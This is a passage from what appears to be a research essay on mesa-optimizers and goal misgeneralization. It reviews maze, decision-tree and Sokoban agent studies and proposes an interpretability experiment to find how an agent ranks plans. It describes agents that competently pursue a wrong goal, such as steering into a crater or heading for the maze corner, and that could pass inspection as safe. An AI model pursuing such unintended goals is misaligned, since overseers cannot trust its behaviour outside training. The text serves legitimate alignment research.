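| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The program does not represent future positions or compare plans, but it behaves much like an agent whose goal is red ground. It can start from many positions and correct its course on the way, and if someone paints the pad blue and a crater red, it steers competently into the crater.

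*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The agent's whole policy was a decision tree, a short series of questions about what it could see. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava was always in the same place. The agent succeeded consistently, but the tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had no rule for going around the lava or for finding a goal somewhere else.

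The researchers could read the tree, so they could see the problem before testing the agent on new layouts. After they trained the agent on random layouts, it solved those too. If they had searched the first tree for a hidden planner, they would have found nothing and might have called the tree safe.

One participant in the forum discussion, who was quite uncertain, argued that simple rules can misfire but cannot do serious damage, because an agent needs optimization to be capable in enough situations to pose a serious risk. Another pointed out that people evolved to search over possible actions, which would be odd if bundles of heuristics worked equally well in complex environments.

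The post replies that an agent could combine the two, using fixed rules to decide what to do and powerful searches to work out how, such as finding the fastest route to Paris. If a rule chose the wrong city, the search could still work perfectly. The harm would come from the rule, so examining only the search would not reveal the problem.

Like Demski, some writers would therefore drop the requirement of an internal search. One suggestion in the forum discussion *is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* is to call a network a mesa-optimizer whenever it is useful to interpret it as having goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that, under a broad enough definition, a misaligned mesa-optimizer and an agent with goal misgeneralization may be the same thing. A definition that broad fits the lunar lander, but it doesn't distinguish a network that follows fixed rules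 from one whose search could find new routes to the wrong goal.

### The missing experiment

To connect planning with goals, researchers could train an agent in levels where two objectives always agree, confirm that it plans, and then test it in levels where the objectives differ. They would then need to find what ranks the plans inside the network. No published experiment seems to have done all of this.

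Several studies have examined goals through behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes where, for example, the cheese was always in a corner. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it also scored the mice for reaching the corner, a score not used in training. The less cheese the mice collected, the better they tended to score for reaching the corner, so they had kept their skill but applied it to the wrong goal. The results do not show how the networks represented either goal.

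*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 15 convolutional layers that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When tested on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the network went to the cheese in some and to the corner in others. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

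Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of mazes. It changed in 11 percent when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse more effectively, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

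Mini and colleagues found a representation of one goal, the cheese, and could use it to partly redirect the network. They did not find a matching representation of the corner, nor did they find a plan or anything that compared the two destinations. The straight-line distance to the cheese also affected the network's choice, even after they accounted for walking distance. An agent that compared routes through the maze would have little reason to use straight-line distance.

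Taufeeque and colleagues came close to finding what ranks the Sokoban agent's plans. They placed two unfinished routes in its memory, and the agent usually chose the one that connected first. But they had not trained the agent on two objectives that agreed.

A new Sokoban agent could combine these approaches. Each level would have one box and two targets, a gold one worth 3 points and a grey one worth 1, and would end when the box reached either. In training, the gold target would always be nearer, so "take the more valuable target" and "take the path that connects first" would give the same choice. In the test, the gold target would be 8 pushes away and the grey one 4. Researchers would then make two edits inside the network, one swapping its representations of gold and grey and the other erasing enough of the shorter path for the longer one to connect first.

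| How the agent ranks plans | Choice without edits | After swapping gold and grey | After erasing part of the shorter path |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the target's value | Gold | Grey | Gold |
| By which path connects first | Grey | Grey | Gold |

A heuristic such as "push towards gold" would give the same results as ranking by value. To rule this out, researchers would have to suppress the agent's representation of the path to the gold target but keep its representation of the target. An agent that ranks plans should then choose grey, while one that follows the heuristic should still push towards gold. If the agent ranks by value, the next step would be to find the component that favours paths to gold and reverse its effect. The agent should then prefer grey in new layouts too, and still plan competently to reach it.

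Garriga-Alonso's idea of using networks with known rewards would provide a control. Researchers could train one agent in levels where value and distance vary independently, so that it has to learn to rank targets by value, and another in levels where both targets are worth the same. If the method could not distinguish these two agents, its result for the ambiguous agent would mean little.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts an agent's later preferences from the sequence of tasks it was trained on, without looking for the goal inside the network. Its model has only a few hidden quantities and assumes that a goal's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as colour and shape. The model's predictions are imperfect, but it could be useful in the Sokoban experiment, because it would give researchers a prediction about gold and grey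 before they examined the network.
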